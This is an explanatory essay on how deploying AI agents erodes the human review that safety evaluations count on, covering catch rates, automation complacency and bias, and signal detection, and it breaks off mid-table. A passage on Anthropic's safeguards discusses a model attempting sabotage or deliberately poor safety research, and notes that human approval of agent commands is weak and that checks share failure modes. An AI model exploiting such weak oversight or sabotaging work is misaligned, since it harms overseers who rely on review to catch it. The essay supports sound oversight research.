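# How AI Deployment Changes the Human Checks That Safety Evaluations Assume

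## Why work changes when an AI system is introduced

Developers usually test an AI system before it goes into ordinary use. A *pre-deployment evaluation* is any such test or risk assessment, such as scoring the system's answers to a fixed set of questions or analysing what could go wrong on a hospital ward. No evaluation finds every error, so evaluators often rely on people to catch the rest, such as a radiologist who also looks at the scan or an engineer who approves the code. But once the system is in use, it changes how these people work, and they may no longer catch errors at the rate the evaluators expected. Researchers who study automation in aircraft and industrial plants were working on this problem decades before today's AI systems existed.

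### One approved change

Suppose an online travel company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software over many steps with little direction. An engineer asks it to change how the company calculates refunds. The agent rewrites part of the billing code and adds six tests, all of which pass. The engineer reruns the tests, skims the new code, cancels a trial booking, sees the right amount come back and approves the change. But the new code also refunds vouchers as cash. The error doesn't cause a crash, and neither the tests nor the trial booking involved a voucher, so nobody notices until the accounts department finds it a month later.

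This case is invented, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee AI agents, describes similar failures. Participants were busy testing and inspecting but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault.

Suppose the agent's developer had written in a risk assessment before release that an engineer reviews every change, and had counted this as a safeguard. The developer would have been assuming at least five things about the engineer. The first is attention, meaning that the engineer reads the thirtieth change of the week as closely as the first. The second is skill, meaning that the engineer knows enough about refund code to see a fault in code they didn't write. (Companies usually assign oversight to experts in the field or people trained to spot AI failures for this reason, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes.) The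 third is enough time to do the review properly. The fourth is the authority to hold up the release without being overruled by a manager. The fifth is presence, since a busy team can set the agent to approve its own small changes, and then no engineer reviews them.

Presence is the easiest of the five to confirm and the weakest as evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that developers tell users to "double-check" while giving them almost no means to do so. They also explain why evaluators rely so heavily on people. An agent can take so many sequences of actions that no tester could list them all in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs.

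### Terms and some arithmetic

A *workflow* is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs, reviews and decisions through which a piece of work gets done, such as the travel company's process for taking a change from request to release. A *human check* is a point in the workflow at which a person can detect, correct or stop an error by the system. The *reviewer* is the person who carries out the check, whatever their job title. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that the check detects, and the *miss rate* is the share that it does not detect. An *escaped error* is one that passes every check and takes effect, as the voucher error did.

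For a workflow with a single check these quantities fit together simply. If the system handles *n* items, makes an error in a share *e* of them, and the reviewer has a catch rate of *c*, the expected number of escaped errors is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 code changes and 40 are faulty. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the faults, 4 escape. If they catch only 60 percent, 16 escape, four times as many, even though the agent's performance hasn't changed. Repeating the original test of the agent would not detect the increase, because that test measures only *e*, the agent's error rate.

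The same formula can also favour the new arrangement. If a better agent makes only 10 errors in 1,000 changes, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them lets 4 through, which is where the example started. So a weaker human check does not by itself mean a less safe workflow. (It might still, if the errors that remain are the costly ones, or the ones that reviewers find hardest to see. The formula counts all errors alike.)

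The *static workflow assumption* is that the people and procedures around the system will work the same way after deployment as they did when it was evaluated. In the formula, this means treating *c* as a constant. Evaluators seldom need to state the assumption, because they can measure the agent, write "with human review" beside the result, and leave readers to assume that the review will stay the same.

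### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument against treating the human contribution as a constant. It discusses computers taking over manual work from operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The irony is that designers automate a plant to remove human weaknesses, but then depend on people for the work that automation has made them worse at.

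Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, but can automate only tasks that he or she knows how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Bainbridge divides these into two kinds of work. The operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is running correctly, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

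Taking over manual control requires practised skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Worse, such an operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a failure in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

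It also requires knowledge, which people retrieve more easily the more often they use it. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement. Finally, the operator needs a current picture of what the plant has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but someone who has to step in suddenly does not have it.

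These losses matter most when operators have to take over, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Operators then need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made them less skilled.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was even harder, although it looks like the easier job. People cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

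A company that installs a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it, has set what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

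The systems that need human help least often may need the most spending on operator training, because the work itself no longer provides practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant were its former manual operators, who had skills their successors would lack. The same could happen with AI. If a developer tests a system with today's experienced engineers as reviewers, engineers who learn the trade while working with the system might never reach the catch rate the test measures.

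An argument about chemical plants does not fully apply to someone reading code or a contract. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas most reviewers have minutes or days, and Bainbridge granted that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The travel company's engineer could have stopped to write a voucher test, but nothing made them suspect a problem. On the other hand, a plant operator can compare the computer's behaviour against target values, while AI systems that write text or code often produce work with no single correct answer to check it against, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

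The frequency of errors also affects how much practice reviewers get. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of it. Reviewers of a mediocre AI system likewise get regular practice at handling errors, but they get less as the system improves.

Human-factors researchers call the combined effect the *out-of-the-loop problem*. People who supervise a task they used to perform lose track of its state and some of their ability to do it, so they respond badly when the automation fails. *Automation*, design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that users cannot maintain awareness of a system passively and calls for giving them an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, whose users have the extra burden of policing the agent while trying to get their own work done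 with it. Others have extended Bainbridge's argument to creative work. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), for example, applies it to designers of software interfaces.

### The substitution myth

Bainbridge explains what happens to the operator. A second argument is that planners mistakenly assume that giving one function to a machine leaves the rest of the job unchanged. This assumption underlies a method the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1951, which compares people and machines function by function and gives each function to whichever performs it better. Engineers came to call the resulting tables MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

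Human-factors researchers call this belief the *substitution myth*. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that dividing up tasks by "who does what" cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. *Impacts of machine learning on work* gives the example of a program that diagnoses faults. The program is useful only if someone notices a problem, collects the information to feed in, explains the diagnosis to the user and carries out the repair. All of that work and the program have to adjust to each other.

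The voucher error shows how the damage can happen. On the company's flow chart, the agent took over "write the code" and the engineer kept "review the code". But the engineer had also learned where the billing system handles vouchers by writing the code. Nobody had listed this learning as a task, because it was a by-product of one, and it stopped when the agent took over the writing.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, say that substitution can hold if the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) also allows that a machine can take over some tasks with no overt effect on the operator. Letting a program sort requests by date, for example, probably doesn't reduce what anyone learns about refunds. Checking is a much less promising candidate for substitution, because a reviewer's ability to check depends on what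 else the reviewer does all day. Evaluators who treat the surrounding work as unchanged should therefore be able to explain why it would be.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Planners may have the workflow wrong even before an AI system arrives. Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, how people assume work is or should be done, from *work as done*, how it is actually done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, considers the gap easy enough to close when people plan their own day, because they notice at once when the plan fails. It is much harder to close when one group writes procedures for another from a distance, with information that is late or partly obsolete. Developers are in this position when they write "a human reviews each change" about a company they have never visited.

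Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from the operating room. Anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but it did not show rapid changes in blood pressure in a form they could use. They worked out an elaborate routine of plugging, labelling and zeroing, and went through it before every operation to get the display they wanted, which they called the "normal" screen. The equipment depended on this work, which no designer had imagined.

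So the gap between the written procedure and actual practice is not simply disobedience, and forcing people back to the procedure can make matters worse. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) makes a similar point about airline pilots, whose private tricks and cautions usually make up for awkward features of cockpit automation. This helps keep passengers safe, but it also means that part of the safety record depends on habits that nobody has written down and that the next change of equipment may wipe out.

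Hollnagel and Dekker call the worker designers have in mind the "Worker-as-Imagined", who is mostly compliant but creative when necessary. They find that designing for such a worker contributed to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training, and nobody had told them about the software that forced the nose down.

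An evaluation that relies on human review also assumes a description of how reviewers work, and that description can be wrong in two ways. It may be false from the start, if reviewers never read the code as closely as the developer supposed. Or it may be accurate at the time of the test and become false later because, as Hollnagel says, work as done is "a moving target". Better observation before release can correct the first error. The second is the static workflow assumption in the strict sense, and evaluators can detect it only by observing the work again after people have used the system for some time.

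### Four changes

Introducing an AI system can change four things, together or separately: the reviewer's attention, the reviewer's skill, the amount and division of work, and the checks themselves. None of these changes is always harmful. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which helps while it stands, hurts when it falls, and falls harder the taller it is.

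Automation can weaken or misdirect people's attention. People who have found a system reliable may monitor it less, which is called *automation complacency*. They may also tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it, which is called *automation bias*. Automation can also improve attention. An autopilot may free a pilot to think ahead in an emergency, and an agent that handles the routine parts of a change may let an engineer think about vouchers.

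*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work that exercised it. But Woods and Sarter stress that technology can enhance expertise as well as degrade it, and that new automation creates a need for knowledge nobody had before. For example, an engineer may write refund code less fluently than last year but be much better at recognising the mistakes this agent tends to make.

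An AI system can quickly change the amount of work people have to do. If an agent writes ten changes in the time an engineer took to write one, someone must review all ten, and the company may assign the extra reviews to whoever is free. Woods and Sarter warn that automated systems tend to demand the most effort when people are already busiest. But the system may equally take tedious work off an overloaded team, leaving more time for each review.

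Finally, managers can alter the check. They may drop a second signature, review only a sample of changes, or hand the checking to another program. A program can be the better checker, provided someone would notice if it stopped working. Bainbridge concluded that people were unable to watch for rare faults and that an automatic alarm had to do it.

These changes in the work also affect one another. Reviewers with more items to review have less time for each, and a manager who sees them approve nearly everything may decide that the review is a formality. When the catch rate falls, the right remedy depends on which change came first. A refresher course, for example, will do little for an engineer who has ninety seconds to review each item.

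## How evaluations represent the people who check the system

Evaluators can detect these changes only if their evaluation includes the reviewers in some form. Some run their tests with real people, but that is slow and expensive. It is easier to leave the reviewers out, assume a number for how well they perform, or name them as a safeguard without measuring what they catch.

### Benchmarks without reviewers

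A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare AI systems on equal terms. Developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence of *alignment*, roughly whether a system behaves as its developers and users want. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines 16 benchmarks to test how well these scores support claims about systems in use.

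Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight features, including how realistic its workflow and oversight were. A benchmark scored 0 on this feature if it tested isolated answers with no workflow, policy or oversight. It scored 1 if it included some workflow or tool use but did not seriously evaluate responsibility, review or policy constraints. It scored 2 if success depended on something like a policy, a review structure or a limit on the system's authority.

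Only one of the 16 benchmarks, τ-bench, reached the top score. It tests an agent that serves a simulated customer and has to follow a company's written policies. Ten benchmarks scored 1 and five scored 0.

Even these scores overstate how far the benchmarks include a human check. WildBench, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena each scored 1 because their prompts came from real users, which makes the questions realistic but doesn't put anyone in a position to catch a wrong answer. τ-bench got the top score for having policies, which is enough under the scale, and the passage the coders cited for it doesn't mention a reviewer either.

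Another of the eight features, verification support, was whether a benchmark measures how well the system helps its user check an answer, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on it. This omission matters for the catch rate because a reviewer who has to find the sources alone will probably check fewer of them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether verification support depends on the model alone. They gave three models the same questions under four sets of standing instructions, one of which was to state assumptions and uncertainty and suggest ways to check the answer. Under that set, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four. The experiment shows that one company's reviewers may get much more help than another's from the same model because the companies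 give it different standing instructions, which a test of the bare model would not cover. No users took part, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors.

Sixteen benchmarks are a small sample, and the team took its eight features from research on how people interact with computers. The team concedes that features from another field would have produced a different audit. The gap also extends beyond benchmarks. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature with mandatory human checkpoints, notes that evaluators of systems with human validation rarely examine whether users trust the output without checking it.

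### Review as an assumed number

Other evaluations include the reviewers but assume how well they perform. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the AI company Scale AI, presents a method for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent. The company chooses a reliability target, and the method finds the cheapest rule that meets it by sending some of the agent's work to a person.

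They tried it on 16 agents and 750 audits of patient records. One audit, for example, asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states how confident it is. If its confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands, and otherwise the case goes to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *h*,

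where *k* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. (This *h* is not quite a catch rate, because it also falls when a reviewer overturns a verdict that was right.)

The team could measure *k* and *a* by running the agents. But nobody had reviewed all the cases that the rule would send to a person, so they assumed that *h* was 0.9 for every agent. They write that when nobody carries out the review, its success rate "must be supplied" as an assumption, and that any approval is conditional on it.

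With Claude Sonnet 5, the rule sent 29.6 percent of cases to review, and the estimated reliability was 0.856. Reviewers were assumed to be right 90 percent of the time, so the reviewed cases contribute 0.296 × 0.9, or about 0.27. Nearly a third of the estimated reliability therefore depends on an accuracy figure that nobody measured. The assumption also capped reliability at 0.90 in this trial, because no agent was right more than 90 percent of the time even on the cases it was most confident about.

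Chatrath and colleagues show how much depends on *h* by calculating the lowest value at which each agent would still meet a reliability target of 76 percent. For Sonnet 5 it is 0.677, so reviewers could do much worse than assumed and the agent would still meet the target. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 0.890. If real clinicians resolved 85 percent of the cases they received, Sonnet 5 would meet the target and GPT-5.6-Luna would not. A hospital could compare its own staff's performance with these thresholds, but not with the phrase "subject to human review".

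The weak point is using the same *h* throughout. The rule sent between 11 and 100 percent of cases to review, depending on the agent. Reviewing a small share of cases is a very different job from reviewing all of them, and the cases an agent is least sure of may also be the hardest for a clinician. The team acknowledges that *h* may vary with the threshold. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the similar point that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on their competence. It did not test reviewers either.

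*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) treats experts' judgement as the definition of a correct answer. Experts judge a trial batch of AI answers, and a statistical procedure then selects a rule for releasing later answers without review while keeping their error rate below a set limit. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released rose from 2.5 percent to about 24 percent as experts judged more answers. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 5 percent.

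Treating experts as the standard makes sense here because the company only wants the AI to match the quality of its own staff. But it also assumes that the experts miss no errors. If they overlook a fifth of the errors in the trial batch, such as figures taken from the wrong year, a rule that appears to release 5 percent errors actually releases 6.25 percent. The guarantee also requires the AI components and their operating rules to stay the same between the trial and ordinary use.

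### Review as a listed safeguard

Developers may also rely on human checks without quantifying them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers, among other things, the company's own use of its Claude models. The safeguards it lists include mandatory manual review of code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and employees' reports of surprising behaviour, which they make through a button in the software or in internal chat channels.

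Anthropic argues that its safeguards together would probably expose a model that made many attempts at sabotage, though it does not claim that any one of them gives strong assurance. But it says it put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable the staff reports are, and it is not confident that they would reveal every important kind of problem. The appendix on these safeguards gives detection rates for an automated monitor but none for the people who review code.

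That appendix does include useful observations about how the human checks work in practice. Employees are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days with a new model, so an evaluator who measured reporting then would probably overestimate it for later months. Employees also approve many of the commands that the company's coding agent wants to run. Anthropic judges this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because people become less careful when almost every review finds nothing wrong. Most users also let the agent make code changes without asking.

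The company expects its reliance on people to become harder to justify. At the time, it said that Claude did not commonly do any critical part of its research without frequent human participation and review. It considered this human involvement only a weak protection against a model that deliberately did poor safety research, and expected the protection to weaken further as the company automated more of the work. Any later change to how staff review or approve code would also make the list of safeguards outdated.

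Without a catch rate, a reader of the list cannot tell how many errors get through, or how much worse the review could become before the conclusion changed. Anthropic's reviewers may still find most faults, and Anthropic can watch its own workflow directly. An invented figure might also mislead readers more than giving no figure.

### What happens to a forecast when the catch rate falls

Written with the miss rate, the earlier formula for a workflow with one check is

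escaped errors = outputs × error rate × miss rate.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same expression. It is a theoretical paper about fields such as patent examination and peer review, where AI lets people submit far more work than before.

Suppose the travel company replaces its coding agent with a faster and more accurate one. Before the switch, its engineers caught 80 percent of the faults. The evaluator measures the new agent's error rate correctly, expects four times as many changes, and assumes the engineers will still catch 80 percent of the faults, but they catch 50 percent. The figures are invented.

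| | Old agent | New agent, forecast | New agent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Faults escaped | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| Escaped faults per change | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |

The evaluator forecast 16 escaped faults and the company got 40, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, both in total and per change. The rate per change is 1 percent, the same as with the old agent. Whether the company is worse off depends on whether it cares more about the rate or the total. A customer affected by a single change faces the same risk as before, but the accounts department has four times as many faults to clean up. Naito argues that where errors can do severe harm, people should judge safety by the total number of failures. But if other people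 would otherwise have made the extra 3,000 changes, with more escaped faults, the company may be better off overall.

The company might not notice. Naito points out that institutions see and respond to only the errors they catch, and here the engineers catch 40 faults both before and after the switch. A manager who tracks that total would see no change, while one who tracks faults caught per code change would see the rate fall from 4 percent to 1 percent and might attribute the drop to the better agent.

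The formula also shows how much worse the reviewers can get before the gain from a better agent disappears. Call the old error and miss rates *e*₁ and *m*₁, and the new ones *e*₂ and *m*₂. If the number of outputs *n* stays the same, the two arrangements let through equally many errors when

*n* × *e*₁ × *m*₁ = *n* × *e*₂ × *m*₂, which means that *m*₂ / *m*₁ = *e*₁ / *e*₂.

The rate of missed errors per change stays the same if the engineers' miss rate rises by the same factor as the agent's error rate falls. The new agent's error rate is 2.5 times lower, but the engineers' miss rate rose from 20 to 50 percent, also a factor of 2.5, so the rate per change did not move.

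When the volume also changes, the company has to compare the total number of faults. The old agent produced 50 and the new one produces 80. To keep escaped faults at 10, the engineers would have to catch 70 of the 80, or 87.5 percent, which is a larger share than they caught before.

Whether a more reliable agent reduces uncaught errors depends on how much the reviewers' miss rate changes, and people seldom quote that rate. If the catch rate falls from 98 to 95 percent, the miss rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, which cancels a 2.5-fold reduction in the agent's errors. But the miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a large enough reduction outweighs any decline in review. If reviewers originally missed 20 percent of errors and a new agent makes fewer than a fifth as many, fewer errors get through even if nobody reviews anything.

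### When checks share a cause of failure

Most workflows have more than one check. The travel company runs automated tests and then has an engineer review the change. Suppose each check misses 20 percent of faults. Multiplying the two figures gives the share that gets past both, 4 percent, only if the faults that pass the tests are no harder for the engineer to spot than any others.

Suppose that out of 100 faults, 80 are ordinary and 20 involve vouchers, which neither the tests nor the engineer handles well. Each check misses 5 percent of the ordinary faults and 80 percent of the voucher faults, which makes 4 + 16 = 20 misses, so each still has a miss rate of 20 percent. But 64 percent of the voucher faults (0.8 × 0.8), or about 13 of the 20, pass both checks, while hardly any ordinary faults do. About 13 percent of all faults therefore escape, more than three times the 4 percent we get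 by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, gives a general formula for the probability that two parts of a process both fail. This probability is the product of their average failure rates plus their *covariance*, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the voucher example, the product is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.09. The covariance is zero if how hard a fault is for one check to catch is unrelated to how hard it is for the other, and positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both.

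Checkers can make the same mistakes without communicating. Ghanem recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

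The problem affects the escaped-error formula even when there is only one check, because the formula multiplies the system's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate. That works if the miss rate is measured on the system's own errors. But evaluators may measure it on *seeded errors*, which they deliberately place among real items, and these may be easier to spot. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means that the checker misses both kinds at the same rate. If an engineer misses 20 percent of seeded faults but 50 percent of the agent's, the ratio is 2.5, and a forecast based on the seeded faults will underestimate escaped errors by that factor.

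AI can raise the ratio in new ways. If one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may tend to accept the same patterns that the writer tends to produce. Hiring a separate company to do the review does not solve this if it uses the same model. A human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first may also adopt its mistake. Ghanem notes that researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of models, but not yet across systems that build, defend and attack the same software.

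Code review and staff reports at Anthropic both depend on an employee noticing something odd, so a harmful change that looks ordinary could get past both. Adding more checks of that kind would help less than one would expect from their number. This matters for Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are reassuring in combination.

Checks designed to differ can also fail together less often than independent checks would. The travel company could have its engineer skip what the automated tests already cover and spend the time on vouchers. Each check would then be strongest where the other is weak, so multiplying their miss rates would overestimate how many errors get past both.

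### A comparison with performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have a mathematical theory of a related problem. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant may default. The bank responds by charging a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The outcomes the bank would use to judge the model now depend partly on the bank's own use of it.

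Standard methods in machine learning look for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data. In a later review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this a "static perspective". Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with *D*(*θ*), the distribution of data that results from using the model with settings *θ*. They then define the model's *performative risk* as

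PR(*θ*) = the average of loss(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

where the loss measures how wrong the model is on a case. The settings *θ* appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases on which it makes them.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, meaning one that is the best model for the data its own use produces. Another model might still do better on the data that its own use would produce. One of the conditions is that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the data. If the conditions do not hold, retraining may never settle.

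The travel company's forecast was unstable in a similar sense. The evaluator assumed a catch rate of 80 percent, the company relied on that figure when it quadrupled its output, and the catch rate then fell to 50 percent. A stable forecast would use a catch rate that remains true after the company acts on it. To make one, the evaluator would have to treat the catch rate as dependent on the system and how the company uses it, just as *D* depends on *θ*.

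The comparison is limited because human checks can change even when the model does not. In the original theory, *D*(*θ*) does not change with time, so using the same model at two different dates must produce the same distribution of data. But an engineer may review differently after six months with an unchanged agent, as Anthropic's employees do when they report fewer problems after the first few days. Retraining is also less useful as a remedy, because it needs records of what went wrong and nobody has recorded the errors that escaped, so someone has to look for them.

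### What a test of the model can support

A developer might object that tests of a model are meant to measure the model and should not be faulted for leaving out the reviewers. Much of this is right. A developer with thousands of customers cannot measure every customer's staff, and a test without people is cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories. The escaped-error formula also requires the error rate that these tests supply. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such tests are useful and often necessary, and criticise only the conclusions drawn from them about systems in use.

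To show why those conclusions do not follow, they imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes the model's first answer to the user. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services will behave differently when someone asks about a drug interaction, but a test of the model gives both the same score. Likewise, a test of a coding agent gives the same score for two companies that use it, even if only one has attentive reviewers.

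The objection therefore holds until somebody uses the test result to declare a deployment safe. A finding that the agent makes an error in 2 percent of changes describes only the agent, but calling the agent safe to use on billing code because an engineer reviews each change assumes a rate at which the engineer misses errors, even if nobody states it. In 4,000 changes, the agent would make about 80 errors, of which 16 would escape review if the engineer missed 20 percent and 40 if the engineer missed 50 percent.

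Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the usual measurements of a system in use, such as clicks, response times and completed tasks, show whether it serves the company's goals, not whether its users can check its work. Companies that rely on this monitoring to cover what a test leaves out may therefore miss problems with users' checking. The travel company's count of caught faults was more relevant than any of these measurements, but it still gave no warning.

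A developer can publish the error rate and the worst human performance at which its safety claim would still hold, much as Chatrath and colleagues do for each agent in their trial. Each customer can then check whether its own reviewers perform at least that well. For the travel company, the developer would state that if engineers catch at least 87.5 percent of faults, no more than 10 will get through in 4,000 changes.

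## How reviewers' attention changes as the system proves reliable

The travel company's forecast failed because its engineers caught 80 percent of the old agent's faults but only 50 percent of the new one's. One possible cause is that people watch a system less closely once they have come to rely on it. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms, and distinguish automation complacency from automation bias.

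An engineer who stops reading the agent's changes closely because the last fifty were fine shows automation complacency, and never obtains the evidence that a change is wrong. Automation bias is giving too little weight to evidence one already has. For example, an engineer might see a voucher refunded as cash in a trial booking but approve the change because the agent's summary describes the refunds as correct. An observer often cannot tell which has happened, since someone who accepts a bad recommendation may not have looked at anything else.

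### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88 or about 56 percent. For others, the detection rate switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

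After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine detected about 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent for people whose routine kept changing. This happened even when the constant routine was a poor one, so it seems that predictable performance can make people less watchful even if it isn't good.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. (The sessions were short, so this does not refute Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.) Complacency therefore depends partly on what else a person has to do. An engineer who reviews an agent's code between meetings and their own programming is more like the participants in the first experiment than those in the second.

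Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later research and reached the same conclusion about competing tasks. They found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### Errors of omission and commission

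Automation bias produces *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both with 80 students on a simulated flight task.

Each student flew eight short flights with 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students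 without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions.

The aid still improved the overall score. In Skitka's final report to NASA, which gives more detail on the experiment, the aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events and the unaided students to 83.7. The aid helped with the 88 events it handled properly and did harm on the other 12. Whether it made the simulated flights safer depends on how serious those 12 events were, which the total score doesn't measure.

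The students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots also rely too heavily on automated warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators they could check. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking these pilots how they would respond would therefore have given a manager false reassurance.

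### Rare errors and the reviewer's threshold

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

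*Signal detection theory* offers an explanation. Suppose each item gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, which can be scored on a numerical scale. Scores average 0 for sound items and *d*′ for faulty ones, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The number *d*′ is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell faulty items from sound ones. Because the curves overlap, the reviewer has to choose a threshold and flag every item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also produces more *false alarms*, which are sound items flagged by mistake.

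The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of mistake costs. If a share *p* of the items are faulty, the reviewer should flag an item when its score is at least *β* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

*β* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

This puts the threshold at *d*′/2 + ln(*β*)/*d*′.

Suppose a reviewer has a *d*′ of 2, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5 percent of items are faulty, *β* is 19/20, or 0.95, and the best threshold is 0.97. The reviewer then catches about 85 percent of the faults. Now suppose a better AI system lowers the share of faulty items to 0.5 percent. *β* rises to 199/20, or 9.95, and the best threshold rises to 2.15. This is higher than the average score of a faulty item, so the reviewer catches only about 44 percent of the faults, even though their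 skill and effort have not declined.

| In 10,000 items | 5% faulty | 0.5% faulty, new threshold | 0.5% faulty, old threshold |
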